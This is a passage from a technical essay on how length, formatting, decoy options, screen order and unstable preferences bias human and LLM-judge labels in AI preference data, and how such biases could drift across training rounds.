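In *MedArena*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who asked their own medical questions. The answers the clinicians preferred had a median length of 4,386 characters, compared with 3,804 for the others. After Wu and colleagues controlled for model strength and formatting, the coefficient on length was 0.118 and no longer statistically significant. They conclude that length contributes little to how clinicians judge quality.

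The data don't fully support that conclusion. The 95% interval runs from −0.073 to 0.322, which includes LMSYS's estimate of 0.249, so clinicians may care about length as much as Arena visitors do, or less. The study's formatting coefficients are also hard to interpret. Bold had a large positive coefficient (0.631) and lists had a negative one (−0.399). If the two often appear together, their separate effects can't be estimated reliably from a sample this small.

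Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes by people using the company's chat application, which occasionally interrupts a conversation to show a second model's answer. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the competing answer won 20% of the time, while those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These are raw win rates, not adjusted for which models tend to write long answers, and 2,000 tokens is a very large gap.

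| Study | Voters | Measure of length | Change in odds per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Chatbot Arena visitors | Proportional lead in tokens | +28% |
| Zilinskas and colleagues | French-speaking Compar:IA users | Difference in tokens | +8% |
| Wu and colleagues | Clinicians | Proportional lead in characters | +13% (−7% to +38%) |
| Prolific | General public in the UK and US | Verbosity | −4% |

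Differences among voters could affect the results. Chatbot Arena attracts technically minded enthusiasts, while Prolific recruits from the general population. The clinicians took a median of 55 seconds per comparison, while Wu and colleagues believe most Arena voters take only a few seconds. The effect of formatting may also depend on the task. On Compar:IA, bold text raised the odds by 38.9% when people asked for advice, but the estimate for translation was negative and indistinguishable from zero. Caoui found that formatting helped most when people wanted information or practical guidance.

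Differences in method alone could produce much of the disagreement. "Verbose" usually means using more words than necessary, so an LLM asked to score verbosity may be detecting padding. Prolific says that long answers win when they are long because they are complete, and lose when they are empty. Its result is therefore compatible with voters preferring longer answers overall.

The estimated effect of length also depends on the other features in the regression, as the overlap between length and the type-token ratio on Compar:IA shows, and on how long the answers already are. The clinicians read answers of about 4,000 characters, or roughly a thousand tokens of English, and on Compar:IA extra length made little difference to answers that long. The Compar:IA estimates alone run from 6% to 45% depending on the answers' existing length, a wider range than the differences between the studies'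 point estimates. Until someone applies the same measure and controls to different groups of voters, there is little reason to conclude that those groups have different tastes.

### Bias or a better answer

These coefficients don't show that length or formatting fools people, because both can make an answer more useful. Headings can make a complicated answer easier to use, and LMSYS notes that working through the steps of a reasoning question makes an answer both longer and better. Among the 153 clinicians' votes that came with a written reason, about a third mentioned depth and detail, which usually take more words, and about a fifth mentioned accuracy.

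In Scale AI's regression, answers that took longer to load were more likely to win, even with length and formatting included. Few people are likely to prefer the wait itself. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought, but also that slow answers may be better in some way it didn't measure. Longer answers could also win for an unmeasured reason, so the regression can mislead readers about how much voters value length itself.

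Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether removing the influence of presentation brings a ranking closer to other measures of ability, as it should if presentation merely distorted the votes. They compared the ranking with seven capability benchmarks that don't use human preferences. Adjusting for formatting lowered its correlation with all seven. For the broadest, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the correlation across 38 models fell from 0.717 to 0.703, and to 0.635 after also adjusting for length and language. These differences are within the margin of error, so they don't show that the adjustment makes a ranking worse, but they don't support the idea that it reveals which models are more capable either.

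Individual models can still move a long way. In July 2026, applying style control to the live Compar:IA leaderboard moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted order more believable, but neither model was in the comparison with the Epoch index, so that comparison can't show whether the adjusted order is more accurate.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing voters the same content with different formatting. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, and Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for such an experiment in September 2026. Length is harder to test because changing it usually changes the content too, as probably happened when lawyers judged rewritten legal work. Style control also assumes that a vote depends only on the two answers on the screen,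 but people often violate that assumption when they choose between other kinds of options.

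## Decoys and contrast: how other answers affect a choice

Adding a third option can change how people choose between the first two. Consumer researchers describe three ways this happens. In the attraction effect, adding a decoy makes people more likely to choose the option it is inferior to. In the compromise effect, adding an extreme option makes people more likely to choose the option that is now in the middle. In the similarity effect, a near-copy takes most of its choices from the option it resembles.

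All three effects need a third option, which a rater doesn't have when comparing only two answers to a prompt. They matter mainly when a rater ranks several answers at once and the developer splits the ranking into pairs. OpenAI did this in 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. Each of those pairs looks like any other pairwise label in the data, but the rater judged it alongside seven other answers.

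### Decoys, compromises and near-copies

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and televisions, each described by two numbers. In one set, a six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its rival cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. A decoy for the cheap beer also cost $1.80 but had a rating of only 40, so it was worse than the cheap beer but still cost less than the rival.

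Students chose the decoys only 2% of the time. Adding a decoy still raised the share of students who chose the option that beat it, by 9.2 percentage points on average and in 18 of 24 cases. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The favoured option's share differed by only 3 points between the two sessions, perhaps because many students repeated their first choices.

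The result breaks regularity, the rule that adding an option can't raise the chance of choosing one that was already there. Regularity is weaker than the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule behind the Bradley–Terry model. Under independence, a new option reduces every existing option's share by the same proportion, so no existing share can rise. Any result that breaks regularity therefore breaks independence too.

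Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, replicated the attraction effect with 372 students. Students chose a $1.90 beer 31% of the time against a single rival, 43% when the set included a decoy worse than that beer, and 19% when the decoy was instead worse than the rival.

Simonson also demonstrated the compromise effect, in which people choose an option more often when it falls between the others. He took five calculators, each with more functions and a higher risk of needing repair than the last, and showed students three neighbouring ones at a time. Students chose the 16-function calculator 48% of the time when it was in the middle of the three and 26% when it was at the end. Across eleven such tests, being in the middle raised an option's share by an average of 17.5 points, and nine of the increases were statistically significant.

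His experiment with calculator batteries is closer to a pairwise label, because students read about three options but could choose between only two. One battery lasted 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours with a 4% risk. When the page also described an unavailable 10-hour battery with no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour one. When it instead described an unavailable 16-hour battery with a 6% risk, only 40% did. This violates independence, because the odds between the same two batteries changed from about two to one in favour of the 12-hour battery to three to two against it. When people can choose the third option, a middle option breaks regularity only if it gains more choices from the other original option than it loses to the new one.

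The similarity effect violates independence but not regularity. Suppose two customers choose coffee for every one who chooses tea, and the café adds a second, almost identical coffee. The coffee drinkers split evenly between the two coffees, so each of the three drinks gets a third of the customers. The odds between the original coffee and tea fall from 2:1 to 1:1, which violates independence. Regularity still holds because neither of the original drinks has gained customers.

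Amos Tversky explained this pattern in 1972 with a theory called elimination by aspects. A person picks a feature, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option is left. Near-copies share most features, so they tend to be kept or discarded together, and those that are kept compete with each other. Exploring Economics' *The quirks of human decisions* describes how Tversky tested the theory on simple judgments about dots and on harder choices between gambles and between college applicants. The theory predicted the harder choices best, while a conventional rational model did better on the dots.

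### An old answer that favours a new one

In a hypothetical ranking, a rater compares three answers to the same prompt. The first number is accuracy and the second is layout.

- Answer A: 8, 5
- Answer B: 6, 8
- Answer C, from an older checkpoint (a saved earlier version of the policy): 5, 7

B beats C on both attributes, while A beats C only on accuracy. C is therefore a decoy for B.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, present a choice model with terms for such effects. An option's score is its own value plus adjustments for the other options in the set:

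score of B = own value of B + effect of A on B + effect of C on B + joint effect of A and C on B

A decoy increases the appeal of the option that beats it, and a near-copy reduces the appeal of the option it resembles. In the compromise effect, two extremes together increase the appeal of the option between them. If all the adjustments are zero, the model satisfies independence.

Suppose a point of accuracy is worth 1 to the rater and a point of layout is worth 0.6. A's own value is 11 and B's is 10.8, so with only those two answers the rater prefers A 55% of the time. Now suppose C's presence adds 0.4 to B's score and changes nothing else. B then leads by 0.2, and the rater prefers A only 45% of the time. This drop of 10 percentage points is close to the 8 that Huber and colleagues measured for decoys in the same relative position as C.

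After a few more labelling rounds, the developer stops sampling from the older checkpoint, so C no longer appears. The rater again prefers A 55% of the time. A, B and the rater's priorities haven't changed, but someone who looked only at the pairs would think the rater had started to care more about accuracy.

This change favours the accurate answer, but removing another kind of decoy would do the reverse. An old answer scoring 7 for accuracy and 4 for layout scores lower than A on both and lower than B only on layout, so removing it would make judges less likely to choose A. The direction of the drift therefore depends on what the discarded answers were like.

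C may help B by widening the range of accuracy. A scores 8 and B scores 6, and C extends the range down to 5. Under relative thinking, the wider range makes B's two-point deficit seem smaller, which helps B. Under focusing, it helps A. The 1982 results fit relative thinking better. Decoys that only widened the range of the favoured option's weaker attribute raised its share by 13 percentage points, compared with 4 for decoys that only added another level of its stronger attribute. But doubling the amount by which the decoy extended the range made no difference, so the range alone can't explain the effect.

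Hedgcock and Rao (2009) describe another proposed explanation, in which an attribute gets more weight when several options do well on it. B and C both have good layouts, so adding C would make layout count for more. On either account, C changes how much weight the rater gives each attribute, but only while C is one of the options.

Simonson's explanation is that people who can't easily decide look for a reason they could defend, such as "B is clearly better than C". In his experiment, some students expected to justify their choices to the class, while others knew theirs would stay confidential. The share choosing the $1.90 beer varied with which beer the decoy favoured, between 26% and 42% in the confidential group and between 11% and 44% among students who expected to justify their choices. Raters who expect someone to audit their work may therefore be more susceptible to decoys. If Simonson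 is right, decoys should also have more influence on close calls, which become more common as the policy improves.

The compromise effect could also cause drift. Suppose a rater ranks answers of 200, 400 and 800 words in an early round, and answers of 400, 800 and 1,600 words in a later one. A rater drawn to the middle option would tend to favor the 400-word answer over the 800-word one in the early round, and the 800-word answer over the 400-word one in the later round. The rater would appear to have a growing taste for length, even though they had favored the middle option both times.

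Near-copies can distort the labels if raters pick only the best answer instead of ranking them all. Suppose a rater prefers A to B 60% of the time, and the set also includes a near-copy of A. If the rater picks only the best answer, A and its copy each win 30% of the time and B wins 40%. If the developer then records the winner as beating each of the other answers, A beats B in only 43% of the labels that compare them. A full ranking avoids this because the rater still puts A above B 60% of the time, wherever the copy ranks.

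### Numbers, pictures and text

The original experiments described every option with a pair of numbers. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) tested what happens when people see or taste at least one attribute. In two of their experiments, they changed only how they presented one attribute.

| Choice | How people saw the attribute | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
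|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Chance of winning as a percentage | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Chance of winning as part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a sample image | 53% | 35% |

The target is the option the decoy should help. Both increases with numbers were significant. The fall with television images was not quite significant and did not recur in a larger online study.

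Across 38 studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that described options only with numbers, and in two of the five that added a picture or verbal description. They found none in the 27 studies where people experienced or saw at least one attribute rather than reading a number for it. Those studies used options such as fruit, hotel rooms, jelly beans and films. In one, adding a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" reduced the share of people choosing a normal spring water from 70% to 52%. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect, in which a bad option makes the one it resembles less appealing.

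Most of these studies were individually too small to rule out a 9-point effect, but together they are more persuasive. Nineteen of them followed the same basic design, and the target's share fell in fourteen of these, stayed the same in two and rose in three. On average it fell by about 6 points, roughly the share that the decoys won. If the people who chose the decoys would otherwise have chosen the targets, the decoys had almost no effect on anyone else.

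Frederick and colleagues replicated an older study that had described quality with both a number and words. They reproduced the attraction effect with both present, but it disappeared when they removed the number and kept the words. This is the finding most relevant to AI answers, because a rater who reads three answers gets no numerical scores for accuracy and layout either. Frederick and colleagues argue that numbers make the necessary comparisons easy. With numbers, a shopper can work out that each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000 with one car and $7,000 with another, which is impossible to calculate from a photograph.

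A labelling form could reintroduce numbers by asking for scores before the choice. In another experiment with television images, people who rated picture quality before choosing showed a small attraction effect, as the target's share rose from 34% to 41%. The rise was not significant among people who chose first. But a similar experiment with gambles found no effect even when people estimated the chances first. Scoring each answer's accuracy and layout before ranking might therefore make raters more susceptible to decoys or have no effect.

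In the same year, Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported further failures to produce the effect. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that it appears reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. The two positions are partly compatible, since the critics also found the effect with purely numerical options. In 1982, Huber and colleagues already expected the effect to weaken in more complex choices, because people would find it harder to notice that one option beats another. Simonson, interviewed in Lee (2014), maintained that the effect still applied to shopping, with caveats.

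The attraction effect can't depend on numbers, because researchers have also reported it in monkeys, honeybees and slime moulds. A 1999 hiring experiment found it among people who watched candidates on video and saw no numerical information. But the effect varies greatly from person to person, and in 2018 Spektor, Kellen and Hotaling reversed it by changing how they laid out the options. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) likewise notes that the effect once seemed large and easy to replicate, but its scope is now uncertain.

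In the worked example, then, C might help B, have no effect, or make B look worse by association. None of these human experiments used AI answers, so they don't show which is most likely. Long answers resemble the cases where the attraction effect usually fails, because they differ in many ways, have no numerical attributes, and rarely beat one another on everything a rater cares about.

### Contrast with the previous pair

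Even when raters see only two answers at a time, the previous pair they judged can change how good the current answers seem. That pair usually responds to a different prompt, so it doesn't add an option to the current choice.

Field studies have also found such contrast effects. In a 2014 study of speed dating, Saurabh Bhargava and Raymond Fisman found that people were less likely to want to see someone again if their previous partner had been more attractive. The effect came almost entirely from men, was limited to recent partners, and weakened somewhat with experience. In 2018, Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue found that investors reacted less favourably to a company's earnings when another company had announced surprisingly good results the day before.

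In both studies, people judged one thing at a time. Speed daters accepted or rejected each person separately, and investors priced each company on its own news. These judgments are closer to a "both are bad" vote than to a choice between two answers. On Chatbot Arena, those votes were no more common right after a battle with a strong model, so even this kind of contrast didn't appear.

If contrast makes both answers in a pair seem worse by the same amount, it doesn't affect the comparison between them, just as a higher standard doesn't. This is true even when contrast affects only one attribute. For example, if two beautifully laid-out answers make every later layout seem worse by the same amount, the gap in layout between the next two answers stays the same.

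Contrast can change the label only if it affects the difference between the answers, which it can do in at least two ways. An earlier answer might draw attention to a particular attribute, such as citations, so that the rater marks down whichever of the next two answers has none. Earlier answers might also make the difference between the next two seem smaller. Frederick and colleagues give the example of putting a hand in a bucket of hot water, which makes a tepid bucket and a warm one feel more alike afterwards.

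If a rater compares A and B, without C, after seeing a pair with superb layouts, B's three-point lead in layout might feel like two points. A's overall lead would then grow from 0.2 to 0.8, and the chance that the rater prefers A would rise from 55% to 69%. The speed-dating and stock-market results can't show whether this happens, because a uniform contrast effect would explain them equally well.

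If developers shuffle the queue, contrast of this kind adds noise within a labelling round but doesn't shift the labels in a consistent direction. It becomes drift when all the pairs in the queue improve. By a later round, almost every pair follows one with a good layout, so any tendency to see the remaining differences as smaller would affect most of the labels.

### Decoys for language models

Decoys may also affect the choices of an LLM judge that developers use to rank several answers. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 act as recruiters for six occupations. For a nursing job, one candidate had three years of experience in clinical decision-making and six in patient care, while another had six and three. The decoy had two and five, less than the first candidate in both areas.

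Adding a decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the candidate it was meant to favour in all six occupations, and GPT-4 in five of them. In the sixth, mechanical engineering, GPT-4 showed the effect after the decoy's degree was changed to match the favoured candidate's. The average effect was larger in GPT-4, the more capable model, and a warning in the prompt about decoys did not remove it. A third candidate who was worse than both others made little difference.

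Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant's old CV could act as a decoy for the current one if a database kept both. Answers from an old checkpoint could also act as decoys in a ranking, since they may be slightly worse versions of the new ones.

Earlier tests gave less consistent results. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) measured how much decoys changed the product choices of seven models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families. It tested decoys meant to help the more expensive product separately from decoys meant to help the cheaper one. The product the decoy was meant to help gained share in only five of the fourteen results. The largest gain was 24 points, for the more expensive product, in a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions. With the same model, the cheaper product lost 3 points when the decoy was meant to help it.

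Some of the falls may have nothing to do with decoys. A model that chooses at random picks the target half the time from two options and a third of the time from three, a fall of 17 points. The original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, showed falls of 15 and 17 points, so it may have been choosing at random.

Both studies used models that are now several generations old and options with short, mostly numerical descriptions, the format in which people show the effect most reliably. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a current LLM judge would rank long answers, and weaker still of how human raters would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs detailed information about particular people and compared the models' answers with those people's own across 164 measures. The average correlation was only 0.20, and one distortion they identified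 was that the models behaved too rationally.

Measuring the decoy effect in a language model also requires removing the influence of the candidates' order and letter labels, which is stronger. Valkanova and Yordanov found that the models' choices depended heavily on both, so they ran every test in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

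## Screen order and the stability of close calls

When language models chose between job candidates, the order of the candidates influenced them more than decoy candidates did. Even a comparison of two answers has to put one of them first or on the left. A constant position bias can affect more labels as a policy improves and its answers become closer in quality, because a small advantage is enough to decide a close comparison.

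### A constant bonus for one side

Let g be answer A's lead in score, and suppose a rater adds a constant b to whichever answer appears on the side they favour. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives:

chance of picking A on the favoured side = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g + b)))

chance of picking A on the other side = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g − b)))

The table uses b = 0.2, a mild bias.

| A's lead (g) | No bias | A on the favoured side | A on the other side | Labels that depend on order |
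|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 55% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 67% | 57% | 9% |
| 2 | 88% | 90% | 86% | 4% |

The last column shows the share of labels that would switch to the other answer if the two answers traded places and nothing else changed. This share more than doubles from pairs with a clear difference to equal pairs, although the rater's bias stays the same. This is a mix change, like the growing influence of length in the earlier example.

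The harm depends on how the developer assigns the sides. If a computer shuffles them, each answer appears on the favoured side about half the time, and the bias adds noise without favouring either answer. But if the newest version of the policy always appears on the favoured side against an older one, it will win 55% of the labels even if it is no better, which looks like modest progress.

### What judging both orders does

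Counterbalancing means collecting equal numbers of judgments in each order. Suppose A leads by 0.5 and the bias is strong (b = 1). A wins 81.8% of the time on the favoured side and 37.8% on the other, for an average of 59.8%. Without the bias, A would win 62.2% of the time.

Counterbalancing identifies the preferred output correctly but understates how strongly it is preferred. The logistic curve flattens towards its ends, so the position bonus raises A's chance of being chosen by 19.5 percentage points when A is on the favoured side, but lowers it by 24.5 points when B is there. A developer who converts the average across both orders, 59.8%, back into a score gap gets 0.40 instead of 0.5.

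Keeping the two orders separate avoids the loss. The log-odds of 81.8% and 37.8% are 1.5 and −0.5. Their midpoint, 0.5, is the true lead, and half the distance between them, 1, is the bias.

Many developers who use LLM judges take a cruder approach and record a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflict, as *GenArena* does. In the same example, if the two verdicts are independent, 58% of such pairs become ties. Discarding those ties creates the opposite error, because A wins 73% of the pairs that remain. Under this model, the gap estimated from the remaining pairs is twice the true gap, whatever the size of the bias.

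Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar inflation in *Who Judges Matters*. LLM judges favored answers from their own model family by 6.7 percentage points when conflicting verdicts counted as ties, and by 21.1 points among pairs with consistent verdicts. They warn against treating the larger number as a correction, since dropping the conflicts also changes which judges and pairs are in the sample.

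### Evidence from people

In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. So position can matter a great deal when the options are identical, though choosing among four pairs of stockings differs from comparing two answers on a screen.

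The best example in AI training data comes from Nvidia's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), in which three to five annotators judged each pair of responses. They could reject both responses as invalid, but they couldn't call them equally good. Overall, they preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that annotators may have favoured the response they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Separate helpfulness ratings showed a similar imbalance, with the second response ahead in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. Stronger models could explain this, but the same annotators gave those ratings with both responses in front of them, so order could have influenced the ratings too.

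Most of the imbalance was in mild preferences. Annotators rated the second response "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and the first in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 of the 5.1 points. If stronger models had appeared second more often, we would expect a larger surplus of strong preferences as well. Annotators seem more likely to have relied on order when they saw little difference between the responses, but only an experiment that shuffled the order could establish that.

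On Compar:IA, the French voting site, Zilinskas and colleagues found no position bias. Model A won 49.94% of 137,293 decisive votes, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and its share was close to half in every mode of the site. They call this "consistent with the balanced construction" of the data release. But if its preparers assigned the labels A and B without regard to screen side, the votes would split evenly even if voters favored one side.

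The two results are compatible even if the labels do match the sides. Compar:IA's voters, unlike Nvidia's annotators, could declare a tie, and the analysis leaves ties out, so the pairs most vulnerable to position bias may not have been counted. An average of 50% could also result from some voters favoring the left side and others the right.

### Evidence from LLM judges

Language models can have much larger position biases than these. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that most early judges favoured the first answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three later models 1,120 pairs in both orders. The verdicts were inconsistent 25.3% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for a small Qwen 3 model and 76.2% for a small Llama 3 model.

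Awuni and colleagues collected 9,312 judgments from judges in four open model families. Overall, 55.4% of pairs changed winner when the order of the answers changed. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen, 47.3% for Llama, 53.4% for Yi and 78.8% for Gemma. Across all four families, judges picked the first answer about 78% of the time.

Ordinary inconsistency can't explain the highest rates. Suppose a judge has a favourite answer in each pair and picks it with probability p every time, regardless of order. Two verdicts conflict when the judge picks the favourite once and misses it once:

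chance of conflict = 2p(1 − p)

This is never more than 50%, the rate for a judge who tosses a coin. A judge who ignores the answers and picks the first one with probability q changes winner much more often:

chance of conflict = q² + (1 − q)²

Gemma's rate of 78.8% fits a judge who picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of its content. In the model above, that is a bias of b = 2 on equal pairs. The rates for Llama and Qwen are below 50%, so inconsistency, a milder bias or both could produce them.

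These four families date from 2024, but newer judges don't all do better. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates a separate bias for each judge by presenting summaries in both orders. All three of its judges favoured the later answer, unlike those in *Who Judges Matters*. The bias was almost absent in DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.11), moderate in GPT-4o-mini (0.57) and strong in Claude Haiku 4.5 (2.35). If these figures are log-odds, like b, the three judges would pick the later answer in about 53%, 64% and 91% of equal pairs.

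A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured on one judge applies to another judge, or even to the same judge on a different task. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that the direction of a single model's bias often varied from task to task. If a developer replaces the judge or changes the mix of prompts between labelling rounds, b can change in size and direction, and labels collected in a fixed order will drift with it.

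Some of this instability is predictable. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of four LLM judges, recorded as each judge read a pair in one order. The classifiers were better than a baseline without access to the activations at predicting which verdicts would change in the other order. A developer with a limited budget might use these predictions to choose which pairs to judge twice.

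### Whether close pairs are more vulnerable

The constant-bias model predicts more reversals when two answers are close in quality. Shi and colleagues tested this with 15 LLM judges and over 150,000 judgments. The quality gap strongly affected how consistent a judge was across orders, while answer length had only a weak effect. Judges were also more prone to position bias on pairs where they disagreed with one another.

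Their measure of the quality gap makes part of this result automatic. They calculated each model's win rate against a fixed opponent, counting conflicting verdicts as ties, and defined the gap as how far that rate was from 50%. Suppose a model beats its opponent in both orders on all ten questions. Its win rate is 100% and the gap is 50 points. If the judge contradicts itself on five of those questions, the win rate drops to 75% and the gap to 25 points, even though the answers are the same. Inconsistent judging therefore shrinks the measured gap, whether or not a small gap causes inconsistency.

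*Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code of Science* (2025) provides a cleaner test because it measures quality by review scores, which don't come from the judge. A language model compared pairs of research papers on 20 criteria in both orders. Its verdicts were more consistent when the papers' review scores were further apart. The relationship was statistically significant but weak, perhaps because the researchers had chosen papers of clearly different quality and so had few close pairs.

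Judges are also less consistent on close pairs when they repeat a comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare well-matched answers to 29 questions, 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict, and the rate was often high where the judge's separate scores for the two answers were nearly equal. The order of the answers varied between trials, so position may have contributed to the disagreement. A majority vote needed an average of 11 repetitions to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50 trials.

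Together these studies support the prediction for LLM judges, but not its exact form. Reversals would be more common in close pairs whether a judge had a constant order bias or relied more on order when it had trouble deciding.

### Asking people again

A rater who remembers a pair tends to repeat the earlier choice, so a repeat test needs a delay. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like answers that draw on personal information from their earlier chats. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their previous choices.

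| Strength of the original preference | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

As with LLM judges, a person who picks their favourite with probability p on each occasion will repeat their choice p² + (1 − p)² of the time. Ignoring ties, a repeat rate of 58.6% corresponds to picking the favourite 71% of the time, and 73.9% corresponds to 85%. So even a fairly definite preference can produce many reversals.

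The sample is small, and the difference between mild and strong preferences is within the margin of error. The pairs were also unusual, because each participant judged answers to their own queries and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially in how they used the person's information. A "slightly better" verdict here may reflect a hard trade-off between two distinct answers rather than a close similarity between them.

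The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" pairs for their reward model, which were 291 of the 673 pairs in which people had preferred one answer.

Wang and colleagues take a more favourable view of close calls. In their data, annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of pairs whose responses had equal helpfulness scores. They conclude that annotators can detect differences too fine for a five-point scale by comparing responses.

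This figure measures agreement between people, not one person's consistency over time, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. To get an overall preference, Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair and rounded the result. Suppose annotators had no preference and chose at random between the two "slightly better" options. With three annotators, all would choose the same option 25% of the time. With four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three would always agree. Some of the 45.5% could therefore come from keeping only the three most similar judgments, and how much depends on how many annotators judged each pair.

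The same selection makes the whole dataset look more reliable. Agreement between annotators was 0.489 in the raw preferences, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept the three most similar judgments and removed pairs whose judgments varied too much, and to 0.878 after they dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. The cleaned labels are useful for training, but they provide little evidence of how repeatable an ordinary close call is.

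### Choices that people don't recognise

In choice-blindness experiments, a researcher secretly swaps what a person chose for another option, then asks them to explain their choice. When researchers did this with photographs of faces, people noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of cases. Wu (2026) adapted the method to AI labelling in *Aligning to Illusions*.

Fifty participants read a context and two AI answers side by side, picked the better answer, and then justified their choice on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and no longer showed the answer they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four of theirs.

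Some participants went on to defend the answer they had rejected. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, which linked the name to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

Wu takes this as evidence that context shapes preferences in ways that people can't monitor. The experiment casts doubt on written justifications as a check on labels, since people can write a fluent reason for either answer. But it doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary. Participants never chose between the same two answers again, and a person can have a real preference on one page and forget the text by the next. Some justifications for swapped answers matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. People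 may also trust a study's website to show their choice correctly.

In a separate experiment, Wu calmly told fifteen LLM judges that they had picked the answer they had actually rejected. The judges were more likely to go along with this if their original preference had been weak. The human results don't include a similar comparison.

### Invented on the spot or merely weak

Psychologists have long argued that people often lack a preference until they construct one when asked. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI labels. They distinguish these constructed preferences, which depend on whatever seems relevant at the time, from non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without holding any opinion.

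The researchers' most striking examples come from people who rated the same exchange more than once on a 100-point scale. One person rated a greeting and its friendly reply at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, which the researchers classify as a non-attitude. Another rated a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers call this a constructed preference, because the reply could seem balanced one day and evasive another.

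Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of 44 such inconsistencies as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. They selected cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, so these counts don't measure how common either type is among labels generally. The classification also relied on whether the content gave people any plausible basis for a preference, so a greeting was almost certain to count as a non-attitude.

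More importantly, these were ratings of single answers. If the person's standard shifted equally for all answers, that could produce the same scores without changing which of two answers they would choose.

On the opposing view, inconsistency shows how strong a preference is. If a rater picks A over B 75% of the time, the rater has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model represents as a score gap of 1.1. Individual labels will often contradict each other, but even if A wins only 60% of the time, a majority of 101 independent labels will favour A about 98% of the time. Discarding close calls would leave the reward model with no guidance on small differences.

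Ghafouri and colleagues accept this argument for many constructed preferences, and agree that training on a 75% preference can be defensible. But they object that the same percentage can come from something the model shouldn't learn. For example, if a rater always picks the answer on the left, and the new policy's answer appears there three times out of four, it wins 75% of the labels, just as it would if the rater had a weak preference for it.

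Which account is right matters for drift, because a weak but stable preference becomes noisier as answers converge but keeps its direction, while a preference that raters build from the order, the wording of the instructions or the last few pairs they read can change direction when any of those change. The three-day repeat test can't separate the two accounts. A rater with a settled 71% leaning would repeat their choice in about 59% of cases, and so would a rater who finds a new reason each time but lands on the same answer 71% of the time.

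## How shifting labels change the trained model

In each labelling round, raters compare answers from a policy shaped by earlier labels. If the labels change in a consistent direction, the reward model's scores change too, and training moves the policy towards answers that now score well. Raters therefore compare different answers in the next round.

Drift can occur in this loop even if the raters never change. The reward model may put more weight on style because the remaining differences in substance are too small for it to measure. It may also rank the same two answers differently because raters compared them with different sets of other answers.

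### When small differences are hard to measure

Shrinking gaps change the weights a reward model learns if the model has to estimate substance, such as whether an answer is accurate and complete. The weights did not change in the earlier fluency and length example, which assumed that the model measured both properties perfectly.

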